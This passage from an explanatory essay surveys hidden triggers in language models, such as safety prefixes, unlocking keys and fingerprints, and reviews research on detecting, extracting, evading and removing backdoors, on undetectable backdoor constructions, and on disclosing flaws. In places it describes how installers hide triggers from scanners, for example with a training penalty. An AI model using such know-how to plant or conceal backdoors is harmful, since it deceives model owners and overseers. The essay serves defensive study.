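Yi and colleagues report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. BEAT averaged 99.6% over a range of attacks and models.

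In one of these settings, BEAT had scored an AUROC of 99.84%. When the attacker knew the probe and planted the backdoor so that the phrase had no effect on that request, the AUROC fell to 42.58%, worse than guessing. Another attacker knew the method but not the probe, and made the phrase work only for one class of harmful requests. BEAT still scored 99.69%. This is close to what one would expect of a key, because the attacker could defeat the detector by knowing the probe but gained little from knowing only the method.

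Yi and colleagues call the first attack unrealistic. They argue that the supply of possible probes is practically unlimited, and that the defender can keep the probe secret like a key and change it at random. This is a good answer by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, since a new probe is only a new sentence and requires no training. But in practice the defender needs a large supply of probes. In the main experiments, BEAT picked its probe from ten requests in a public benchmark, and an attacker might prepare for the whole benchmark. BEAT also sends the probe to the model with every message, so anyone who can read that traffic can read the probe.

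A trap for attackers on image classifiers did less well. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, trained classifiers to give a particular label whenever a faint pattern of small squares appeared in an image. An attacker's program searches for a small change to an image that produces the wrong label, so it tends to find one that works like the planted pattern. The classifier's internal activity then resembles a signature that the owner has recorded, and a separate detector flags the image. With every label protected this way, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six standard attacks on four image tasks, at a setting that also flagged 5% of unaltered images. The attacker had the classifier's weights, which is more access than a chatbot's customers have, but did not have the detector. Shan and colleagues planned to replace both the pattern and the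 detector if either leaked.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence before its publication. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack on the basic version that assumes the attacker knows the signature. The attack reduced the AUROC to 2%, meaning the detector nearly always rated honest images as more suspicious than the attacker's. The work took two and a half hours from first reading the code.

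Carlini then showed that an attacker can estimate the signature without being told it, because standard attacks fall into the trap and produce results that resemble the signature. The basic trap fails the test of being hard to extract because it catches attackers by drawing them towards the pattern, which also shows them roughly what the pattern is.

Shan and colleagues included the attacks in the final version of their own paper and suggested a possible remedy. Their detector could check a random 5% of the neurons instead of all of them, and the owner could change the selection at any time with almost no overhead. In tests on handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of the attack that relies on knowing the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. They described these results as preliminary, but the random selection is much more like a secret key than the pattern was.

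Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) soon defeated this remedy. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they attacked a version of the detector that used a random selection of neurons. Their attack succeeded on every image when the detector flagged 5% of ordinary images, and on more than 90% even when it flagged half of them. The defence's designers confirmed that the images escaped detection. But the attack assumed full access to the detector, so the result is weaker evidence about a selection that the owner keeps secret and keeps changing.

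### Which secrets come closest

How closely a secret resembles a key seems to depend mainly on where the owner keeps it. BEAT's probe and the trapdoor detector's choice of neurons are settings in programs outside the model, so the owner can change them without retraining. A trigger's value is part of what the model has learned, so changing it takes training, and nobody can specify exactly which inputs will count as a match. BEAT's probe is the best candidate for a key, provided that attackers cannot see it or prepare for every likely choice.

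Among the trained triggers, the safety prefix comes closest to working as a secret key. The provider doesn't have to give it to anyone and can replace it fairly easily, and none of these results suggests that customers could guess it. They might still be able to get the model to repeat it, since the model processes the prefix with every request. The provider would also need another defense against competing triggers and jailbreaks.

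A fingerprint can be useful even if its trigger makes a poor secret key. Its owner may need it only once, so it has to last and go unnoticed until then. It lasts very well, but it is easier to notice because the response also appears when the prompt is empty or is almost anything in the right template.

Unlocking triggers most need the properties of a secret key, because many users hold the secret and outsiders have a strong reason to look for a way around it. They are also the furthest from having those properties. The medical lock might be adequate for keeping prescription advice from people who ask casually, but a lock that opens for nearly half of jailbreak attempts would not be acceptable for knowledge that could do serious harm, even if its key were good.

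## What remains of the secret once the weights are public

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the safety prefix. Without it, Wang and colleagues' Llama 2 model answered 26.18% of harmful questions. The developer could publish the prefix so that honest users can keep using it, but attackers could then read it too and train the model to comply even when the prefix is present.

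Unlocking triggers and fingerprints are part of the weights, so they still work after release. They last until somebody finds the trigger, finds another input with the same effect, or trains the mechanism away. Most of the tools for doing this come from researchers who want to catch malicious backdoors in downloaded models. The same tools work on an owner's trigger, but then the researchers' "defender" is the attacker and their "attacker" is the owner. Here, "searcher" means whoever looks for a trigger, and "installer" means whoever put it there.

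### Finding an input that works

Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2023, had a lot of help in searching for a language model's secret triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers trained the model to answer 1,000 triggers with 100 fixed texts, ten triggers for each text. They gave contestants the weights, all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them. Contestants had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days on one high-end graphics processor.

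The contest had two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the right text. The other, recall, measured how closely the guesses resembled the real triggers:

recall = average, over the real triggers, of the overlap between each one and the most similar guess

where overlap runs from 0 to 1 and counts shared words and short phrases.

The most successful method starts with an arbitrary string and uses the weights to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target text more likely. It tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), its best run scored 0.987 for output but only 0.167 for recall, compared with a recall of 0.14 for sentences picked at random from text resembling the triggers.

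A searcher could therefore trigger the behaviour nearly every time but hardly ever find the installer's own string. This is a problem for an unlocking trigger, because an attacker can use any input that works. It is less of a problem for a fingerprint. The contestants knew which texts to aim for, but someone who copies a model does not know which odd phrase to look for, and would still not know which keys the owner will try after finding an unintended trigger.

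Hughes, Xing and colleagues found much the same on six newer models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Some of their triggers made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which is close to what an unlocking trigger does. The search method from the competition and a version adapted to look for changes in refusal never recovered a planted trigger, though both found many other strings that worked. A third method, which looks for tokens that sharply change how much the model relies on the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

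They also tried about 12,000 tokens one at a time. The planted token usually scored well, but so did many others, and in one model it ranked only in the middle. Installing the triggers had made the models much easier to jailbreak in general. If training a lock into a model has the same side effect, the lock would weaken the refusals it depends on.

### Memorised training examples

The search is harder for someone who knows neither the trigger nor the response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this case (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to install the trigger.

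The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Models often respond with pieces of their training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, looks for fragments that keep recurring, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

score(x) = average over p of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood]

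where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Attention is how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate, which tends to be little for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy is how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger usually makes it more predictable. Likelihood is how probable the model's normal reply remains. A low total is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest candidates and checks whether any of them really changes what the model does.

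Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed hateful phrase when the trigger is present, and five of six that write insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low.

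The searcher often doesn't need the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an installer could train the model to ignore partial triggers. They did not test triggers that vary with context.

Nobody seems to have run this scanner on a protective trigger. A fingerprint closely resembles what the scanner detects, because a secret string produces the same odd phrase every time. But the fingerprints that Xu and colleagues installed used ten different keys and only a handful of training examples, so the model may have less to leak. The template that the keys share might leak more easily than any one key, and Li and Kim found that the template accounts for most of the trigger's effect.

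The SudoKey appeared in thousands of training examples, so the model is more likely to have memorised it. However, the key sits in the system prompt, while the scanner starts at the user's message and discards system prompts from the leaked text. Someone who suspected a key there could make a small change to the scanner so that it starts earlier and keeps that text.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

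*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. This matters more to an auditor who distrusts the model than to an attacker willing to run it, but it shows that ordinary training can leave clear traces of a trigger in the weights.

Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. Let ΔW be the difference for one of the matrices that process tokens in the early layers, and x[k] the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that layer. Then

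σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x[k]‖

measures how strongly the training changed the model's reaction to that token. On its own this is almost useless, since any two rounds of fine-tuning on the same base model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with a few clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average of σ(k) among clean models) / (their standard deviation)

The method scores each token by its highest z anywhere in the first nine layers and returns the token with the highest score. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

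Khilar fixed the procedure before running it against installers who took various precautions. A result counts as a recovery only if the top token is part of the real trigger.

| What the installer did | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers untrained | 12 of 14 |
| The same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers untrained and filled them with noise | 0 of 8 |
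| Trained the model to keep σ low for the trigger | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The last two precautions worked without harming the trigger. For the last one, the installer adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖ΔW · x[trigger]‖²

where the sum covers the early-layer matrices and λ sets the strength. The trigger still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts was unchanged. An owner could use the same penalty to protect a fingerprint.

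The penalty might not protect the trigger from an attacker who is willing to test several candidates. In all eight penalised models, the trigger no longer came first overall, but it still came first in at least one of the ten places that Khilar's method examines. An attacker can try the top candidate from each place, whereas an auditor who reported ten suspects for every model would raise many false alarms.

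The need for a reference model may give the owner better protection. Khilar's method requires the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it. A company that trains its own model and releases only a fingerprinted version gives the searcher no unmarked base model to compare with. If the company instead fine-tuned somebody else's open model, the base model is already public. The evidence is limited to one artificial task and to models with at most half a billion weights, so it is weak evidence about models of the size people now use.

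### Triggers with a meaning

These methods look for particular strings. An installer could instead use a topic as the trigger, so that the model behaves differently when a conversation turns to, say, winter sports. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model with 8 billion weights when they knew the response but not the trigger. They looked for internal changes that would make the model produce the response on ordinary prompts, then checked which known concepts those changes resembled.

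The method worked on three simple test models. One replied that snow and fruit don't mix whenever a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both concepts. In another, one researcher designed the trigger and a second identified it as astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed in two more realistic cases. One model had learned a made-up medical finding that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, the method found ways to make the model produce it, but none pointed to peanuts. In the other case, it could not reliably recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos". Qin and colleagues aren't sure whether realistic triggers are harder to recover or their methods were too weak. An owner might therefore want to use a topic as the trigger, but it would make a poor key because ordinary users would bring it up by accident.

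### Getting rid of a trigger without finding it

An attacker can get at locked knowledge without the trigger by training the model to answer, because the knowledge is still in the weights. Li and Kim's rebuilt medical lock almost stopped working after further training on general instructions that were not chosen to break it. An attacker who chose the examples deliberately would presumably need less training.

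A fingerprint is harder to remove by further training, because it depends on the model keeping a behavior that most training data does not train against. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) described further training as the largest obstacle to marking models with backdoors, but later results on language models suggest it is less of an obstacle. Khilar's triggers still worked 99% of the time after one pass of clean fine-tuning, and Li and Kim's fingerprints survived several kinds of ordinary training.

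Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found a more promising method for a copier in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). They gave models from three families eight triggers, each made of three rare words. Two triggers switched the language of the text, two changed its mood, two changed its capitalisation, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained a model to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by ordinary text, and tested the other seven.

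Removing one trigger often removed others. Teaching a Llama model with 8 billion weights to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing the capitalisation triggers. Training on similar text without triggers had no such effect. The method also worked on the French and German triggers that the *Gaperon* team had planted during the original training, and removing either one removed the other.

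To explain this, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each component of the model changes its activity when a removal takes place. For removals i and j,

distance(i, j) = Σ over components |change under i − change under j|

A removal was more likely to eliminate a given trigger the closer it was to the removal that would have targeted that trigger. The effect appeared suddenly once the distance between the two fell below a threshold.

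One proposed defence is to plant known triggers in a model and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones. Someone who copies a model could use the same method against its fingerprint. But fixed sentences, the triggers most like a fingerprint, were the exception. They still worked almost every time after other kinds of trigger were removed, and removing one fixed sentence had an uneven effect on the other. All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any run of three strange words. A fingerprint with a different form might be even harder to remove.

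*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to name its own trigger. The model proposes candidates, a program attaches each one to harmful requests, and the model earns a reward for short candidates that lead it to comply. The model makes no progress at first, then starts naming the right string within a few training steps. Retraining the models with the recovered triggers reduced attack success by an average of 73.18% over five kinds of backdoor.

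This is less useful for a downloaded model than it sounds. Before they start rewarding the model, Shen and colleagues train it on reversed copies of the data that installed the trigger, and a downloader doesn't have that data. Anyone searching for the trigger also has to know what it does, which is usually obvious for a lock but hard to work out for a fingerprint.

A copier who recovers part of a fingerprint may not need to change the model. Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before it reached the model, which reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% on average. Editing the weights to remove the token's effect reduced it only to 10%. A company selling query access to a copied model could run such a filter on its own servers, and an owner testing for the fingerprint would usually get ordinary answers.

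### Triggers that nobody can detect

The results of these searches come from experiments, and a better tool next year could change them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asks whether someone who installs a backdoor can be sure it will never be found. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank ever noticing.

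The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In a classifier that judges loan applications, for example, the decision changes if the small details of an application contain a valid signature. Someone who can only send queries has no practical way to find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. Even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the change cannot produce a new one.

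That property would let an owner demonstrate one fingerprint in court without giving away the others. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) develops it into methods for marking a model, admitting authorised users and tracing unauthorised copies. The guarantees for all three cover only attackers who can do no more than query the model. Someone with the weights might find and remove the part that checks signatures.

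Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is undetectable even from the weights. Some training methods begin with a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company follows the method exactly, on the right data, but replaces those numbers with ones that are slightly stretched along a secret direction v. In one version, telling the two apart means deciding whether the numbers came from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

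A company building a model for a bank can draw the model's random weights from either of two distributions. The first is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The second has slightly more spread, by an amount θ, along a secret direction v, most of whose entries are zero. The company knows v and can use it to alter inputs. Cryptographers believe that if θ is small enough, no efficient method can detect the difference without knowing v. If they are right, the bank has no efficient way to tell which distribution the company used, even if it inspects every weight and the random numbers used to build the model.

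The proof covers only simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and compresses the input. Even a searcher with unlimited computing power would fail to detect some of these backdoors.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in already trained image classifiers by adding a small signal to the weights along a secret direction and covering it with random noise. Anyone with the original weights can see that the weights have changed, but cannot efficiently tell whether the change is more than noise. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Further training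 weakened some of the backdoors but not others.

None of this yet provides an undetectable trigger for a practical language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that the original proofs do not carry over directly to modern networks, because the distribution of their trained weights is unknown. It instead conjectures that in some conditions no practical test would find the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues mention a method that would cover language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

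### Why ordinary training gives no such guarantee

In all these constructions, the installer controls something besides the training examples, such as the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this control is essential. If labelled examples are the only source of information about the trigger, nobody can install a trigger that is easy for the model to learn but hard for everyone else to learn.

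The argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The installer collects a set S of examples labelled with V, and trains a model on it. Let B report whether the trained model shows the special behaviour on a given input. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that predicts V. If the installation succeeded, h is right nearly every time, because that is what success means. Training the model was therefore a way of learning the rule, and anyone with as many labelled examples can repeat it. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model will not learn it either.

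Kaneko tested this with four language models and two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret factor, add the results, divide by 1,024, and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a searcher with the same number of examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, neither the models nor the searcher did better than guessing, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

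Kaneko's result does not contradict that of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the two concern weights made in different ways. An owner training its own model could in principle use either method. The published triggers that make language models refuse, unlock or identify themselves all rely on training examples, so Kaneko's result applies to them, and they have no cryptographic protection against someone who has the weights and searches for the trigger.

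Kaneko's theorem, however, assumes that the searcher already has labelled examples of triggers. If a lock has a single fixed key, one such example contains the key, so there is nothing left to reconstruct. Someone who has only downloaded the weights may have no examples, and the theorem does not help them get any.

Kaneko also tried to reconstruct the trigger rules from the weights and the known response, using an existing search tool to propose triggers and the model itself to label them. Each rule required one to ten secret strings to appear together. The search reconstructed rules with up to eight strings. With a limit of 10,000 examples, some attempts failed at nine strings and most failed at ten.

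The result matters more for an improved lock that gives each authorised user a different key, instead of the single shared key that Liu and colleagues used. An owner might build one by training the model to accept any key that satisfies a secret rule. Kaneko's argument implies that people who pooled enough leaked keys could work out the rule and make new keys. They would need at most as many keys as the number of examples the owner used in training, though that might still be more than anyone could collect.

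### Safeguards with nothing to find

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models protected only by later training could withstand, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

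Filtering probably works less well for skills than for facts. If a developer left out material about cyberattacks, for example, a model that programs well could presumably still work out much of what that material would have taught it.

Unlike an unlocking trigger, filtering leaves an attacker no secret to steal and no restriction to remove by further training. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge and pay to train the model on it. But nobody can unlock that knowledge with a trigger either, so a doctor gets the same answer as everyone else. To serve both groups, a developer would have to keep a second, unfiltered model on its own servers, which is the expense that Liu and colleagues hoped to avoid.

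Another approach leaves the knowledge in and makes the model hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. The method is public and has no secret input. Its weakness is that it prepares the model for the attacks its designers thought of. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al.) showed that small changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat defences of this kind.

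*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a model prepared so that retraining it to be better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at everything else. Light training on harmful data achieves little, and heavy training leaves a model that produces nonsense. The harmful training itself triggers the defense, so the owner has no trigger phrase to keep secret.

Surprise adds little to such a trap, because an attacker with the weights can keep an untouched copy. If the first attempt ruins the model, the attacker has lost some computing time and learned that there is a trap. The next attempt can use gentler settings, mix in ordinary text to preserve general ability, or stop before the damage starts. The trap is worth having if these precautions make the attack take far more resources, and the only way to find out whether they do is to test it against people who know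 exactly how it works.

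## Who should be told about a hidden trigger and its flaws

Testers usually have to learn exactly how a mechanism works from its owner, who then has to decide who else should know. The owner of a trigger can separately disclose or withhold four things, each of which benefits different people: that the trigger exists, how it works, its value, and what is known to defeat it.

### Who can use the information

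People who rely on a trigger have the best claim to know it exists. A clinic paying for a locked medical model might otherwise assume an ordinary password check protects it. Customers of a fine-tuning service also have an interest in knowing, because the provider adds its own examples to their training run and 150 tokens to every request.

Telling customers about a hidden trigger puts it at risk, because even a customer who only suspects a trigger can weaken it by training in a competing one, as Li and Kim showed. The risk may be smaller for traps, since professional attackers whom researchers warned about decoys were no better at avoiding them. A provider that says nothing avoids this risk only until customers suspect a trigger, which they may do after reading the published proposals.

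Because those proposals are already public, hiding the method mostly deprives the owner of outside criticism, unless the owner has changed the published version in some important way.

Few people should be told the trigger's value. Knowing a safety prefix doesn't help customers protect themselves, and an attacker who learned it could train against it. Auditors do need it, to compare the model's behaviour with and without the prefix and to confirm that the provider uses the one they tested. People who use an unlocking trigger also need its value, which is one weakness of that design.

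Deciding whom to tell about known failures is hard because both defenders and attackers can use the information. If a certain kind of prompt gets past a medical lock, the clinic would want to know immediately, but the same details would help anyone trying to bypass the lock.

### Three policies for known flaws

People in software security have argued about this case for decades. Hall and colleagues recount that in the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found flaws shared them through email lists and online magazines such as Bugtraq. Publishing everything about an attack at once became known as full disclosure. Its supporters reasoned that customers can't demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, and that a software maker has little reason to pay for repairs nobody demands. Administrators who knew of a flaw could at least switch off the affected program while they waited for a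 repair.

Software makers disagreed. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed researchers for publishing instructions that people had followed to write that year's computer worms. Most users can do nothing with the details of a flaw until the maker releases a fix, while an unskilled attacker can follow instructions he could never have worked out himself.

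Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after a delay. Microsoft first called this "responsible disclosure", but later dropped the name, which implied that other approaches were irresponsible. Because makers might delay forever, Google's researchers set deadlines. They publish after 90 days, or after seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

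Permanent secrecy has supporters too, mainly people who sell or use attacks, including intelligence agencies. Some researchers have also refused to report flaws for free, because the makers of the flawed products profit from the work.

Hall and colleagues add two arguments for eventual publication. First, the flaw exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it, so hiding the attack doesn't remove the danger. Second, other designers can learn from a published attack what not to build. Both arguments apply to triggers, but the first matters more when somebody else is likely to find the flaw.

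### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated how often separate parties find the same flaw, using records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, while OpenSSL had only two such flaws out of 57.

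These are probably underestimates. The count for each flaw stops when the maker releases a repair, since few people report a flaw that is already public. Criminals don't report the flaws they find. But duplicates are also hard to identify. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version because it included flaws that Google's own testing software had reported twice.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, also from 2017, used a rarer source. A private research group gave RAND, an American think tank, access to data on 207 flaws for which the group had built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. RAND then looked at how many had later become public, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains. CyberScoop, a security news site, gives RAND's rates for several periods, and two of those rates can be compared with Herr and colleagues' figures.

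| Time since first discovery or report | Chrome | Android | RAND's private collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 9.5% | 20.2% | 0.87% |
| One year | 10.2% | 21.9% | 5.7% |

After 14 years, RAND's figure was still only 40%.

Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two finders reported it, even if one was on the company's own staff and the other was an outsider. RAND counted only flaws that passed from one group's private collection into public knowledge, so it could not have seen a case where a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet. The teams also studied different kinds of flaws. Many people search browsers and phones for flaws to earn rewards, often with the same tools, while the group whose collection RAND studied had an interest in flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues nevertheless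 reject RAND's conclusion that under 1% of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days.

Neither team studied AI models. A weakness that any chatbot user could stumble on is probably more like a Chrome flaw, and one that requires knowledge of the provider's training recipe may be more like RAND's. For an owner with several known weaknesses, though, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If each has a chance r of rediscovery within a year, and the discoveries are independent, then

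chance that someone finds at least one of m weaknesses = 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If an owner plans to keep ten weaknesses secret for a year, the chance that someone else finds at least one of them is 44% at RAND's rate and 92% at Android's.

Low rediscovery rates can also be explained in two ways. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, presented the two studies together, and RAND offered both explanations in its slides for rates as low as its own. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case a secret one is fairly safe. Or they may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case reporting a single flaw protects people only modestly. Individual prompts that defeat a model's refusals look plentiful, so an owner gains little by fixing them one at a time. The competing trigger is a whole method of attack, so reporting it should help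 much more.

### What attackers do after publication

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited flaws not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The result supports arguments both for and against disclosure, because secrecy had left victims exposed for months but had also kept the number of attackers small.

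Releasing a repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks on decoy computers spiked and then gradually declined after a maker released a repair for an unpublished flaw, presumably because attackers could learn about the flaw from the repair. Repairing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Publication also has a benefit. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

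A provider that runs its own model can avoid most of the spike in attacks that follows disclosure, because it can repair every copy before announcing anything. Copies of an open-weight model face the extra attacks, and they stay unrepaired unless their users replace them.

### Why AI may be different

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns AI researchers against assuming that the conclusions of software security apply to their own field. Publication helps attackers more when they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It helps defenders more when many people will work on a solution, a good one exists, and it is easy to get to everyone who needs it. Software defenders are well placed because a maker can often write a repair and send it out automatically. Many harms from AI have no such repair. For example, if a new technique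 makes forged videos more convincing, no software update can make viewers better at recognising them.

By these criteria, a safety trigger on a provider's servers resembles ordinary software, while an unlocking trigger in released weights is closer to the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe. They argue that the benefit of publication has to be shown in each case, not that researchers should keep everything secret. That benefit would be hard to show for a trigger that nobody can replace.

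Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) are more worried about flaws that are never reported to anyone who can act on them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard report forms for flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes that accept reports on much more than conventional security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also calls for a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. A competing trigger that works against one provider would probably work against any provider using the same method, so reporting it privately to one company would leave the others exposed.

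These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with what the public learns, and Longpre and colleagues mainly with getting reports to the people who can respond. An owner could accept both by welcoming every report and being slow to publish flaws it can't fix. But this depends on how far the owner can be trusted, because a company that decides alone whether a flaw is fixable can call an embarrassing one unfixable and bury it, which full disclosure was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to give an outside auditor the same reports.

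AI also changes the rate of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same tool, and they expect widely available tools to make this more common. If attackers and defenders search with similar AI models, they will probably find similar flaws at about the same time, and rates from 2017 would then underestimate rediscovery.

### What developers publish now

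Some developers already publish the design of a safeguard and keep working attacks private. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's safeguard, in which separate models screen the main model's inputs and outputs. These models are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four people got through all eight levels. The company announced this and described the successful strategies in general terms. This safeguard does not depend on a secret phrase, so the example shows only that a provider can describe its defences openly and still use them.

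OpenAI was more restrictive that July, when it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent on ten questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. OpenAI would learn of a failure, but customers and other developers would hear of it only if OpenAI chose to tell them.

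The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full documents, apart from redactions that national security law requires. A signatory that relied on a hidden trigger to reduce a systemic risk could therefore leave it out of the public summary but should describe it to the AI Office. The exemption is reasonable for the exact trigger, but more troubling if a company uses it to hide that the trigger exists or that it failed half its tests. The company could argue that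 admitting a failure would also undermine the safeguard.

### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

AI companies faced a larger version of this problem in 2026, when their models began finding weaknesses in cryptography. They disclosed much less about findings that affected the security of cryptography already in use.

The easiest case was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating, so publishing a flaw in it put few people at risk. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, recounts how an Anthropic model found a weakness after about 60 hours of mostly independent work, although experts had examined the scheme for two years. For the smallest test version, the work of recovering a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Anthropic published the result in July, and the designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme.

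Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards designed to resist quantum computers, needed more careful disclosure. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, the company shared the results with several panel members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel released its assessment on 30 November, so readers learned of the new attack and its limits on the same day. The attack would need a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more computation than attacks already known.

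CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Trigger owners could usefully report the same things, because finding no successful attacks is weak evidence if the testers spent only an afternoon trying.

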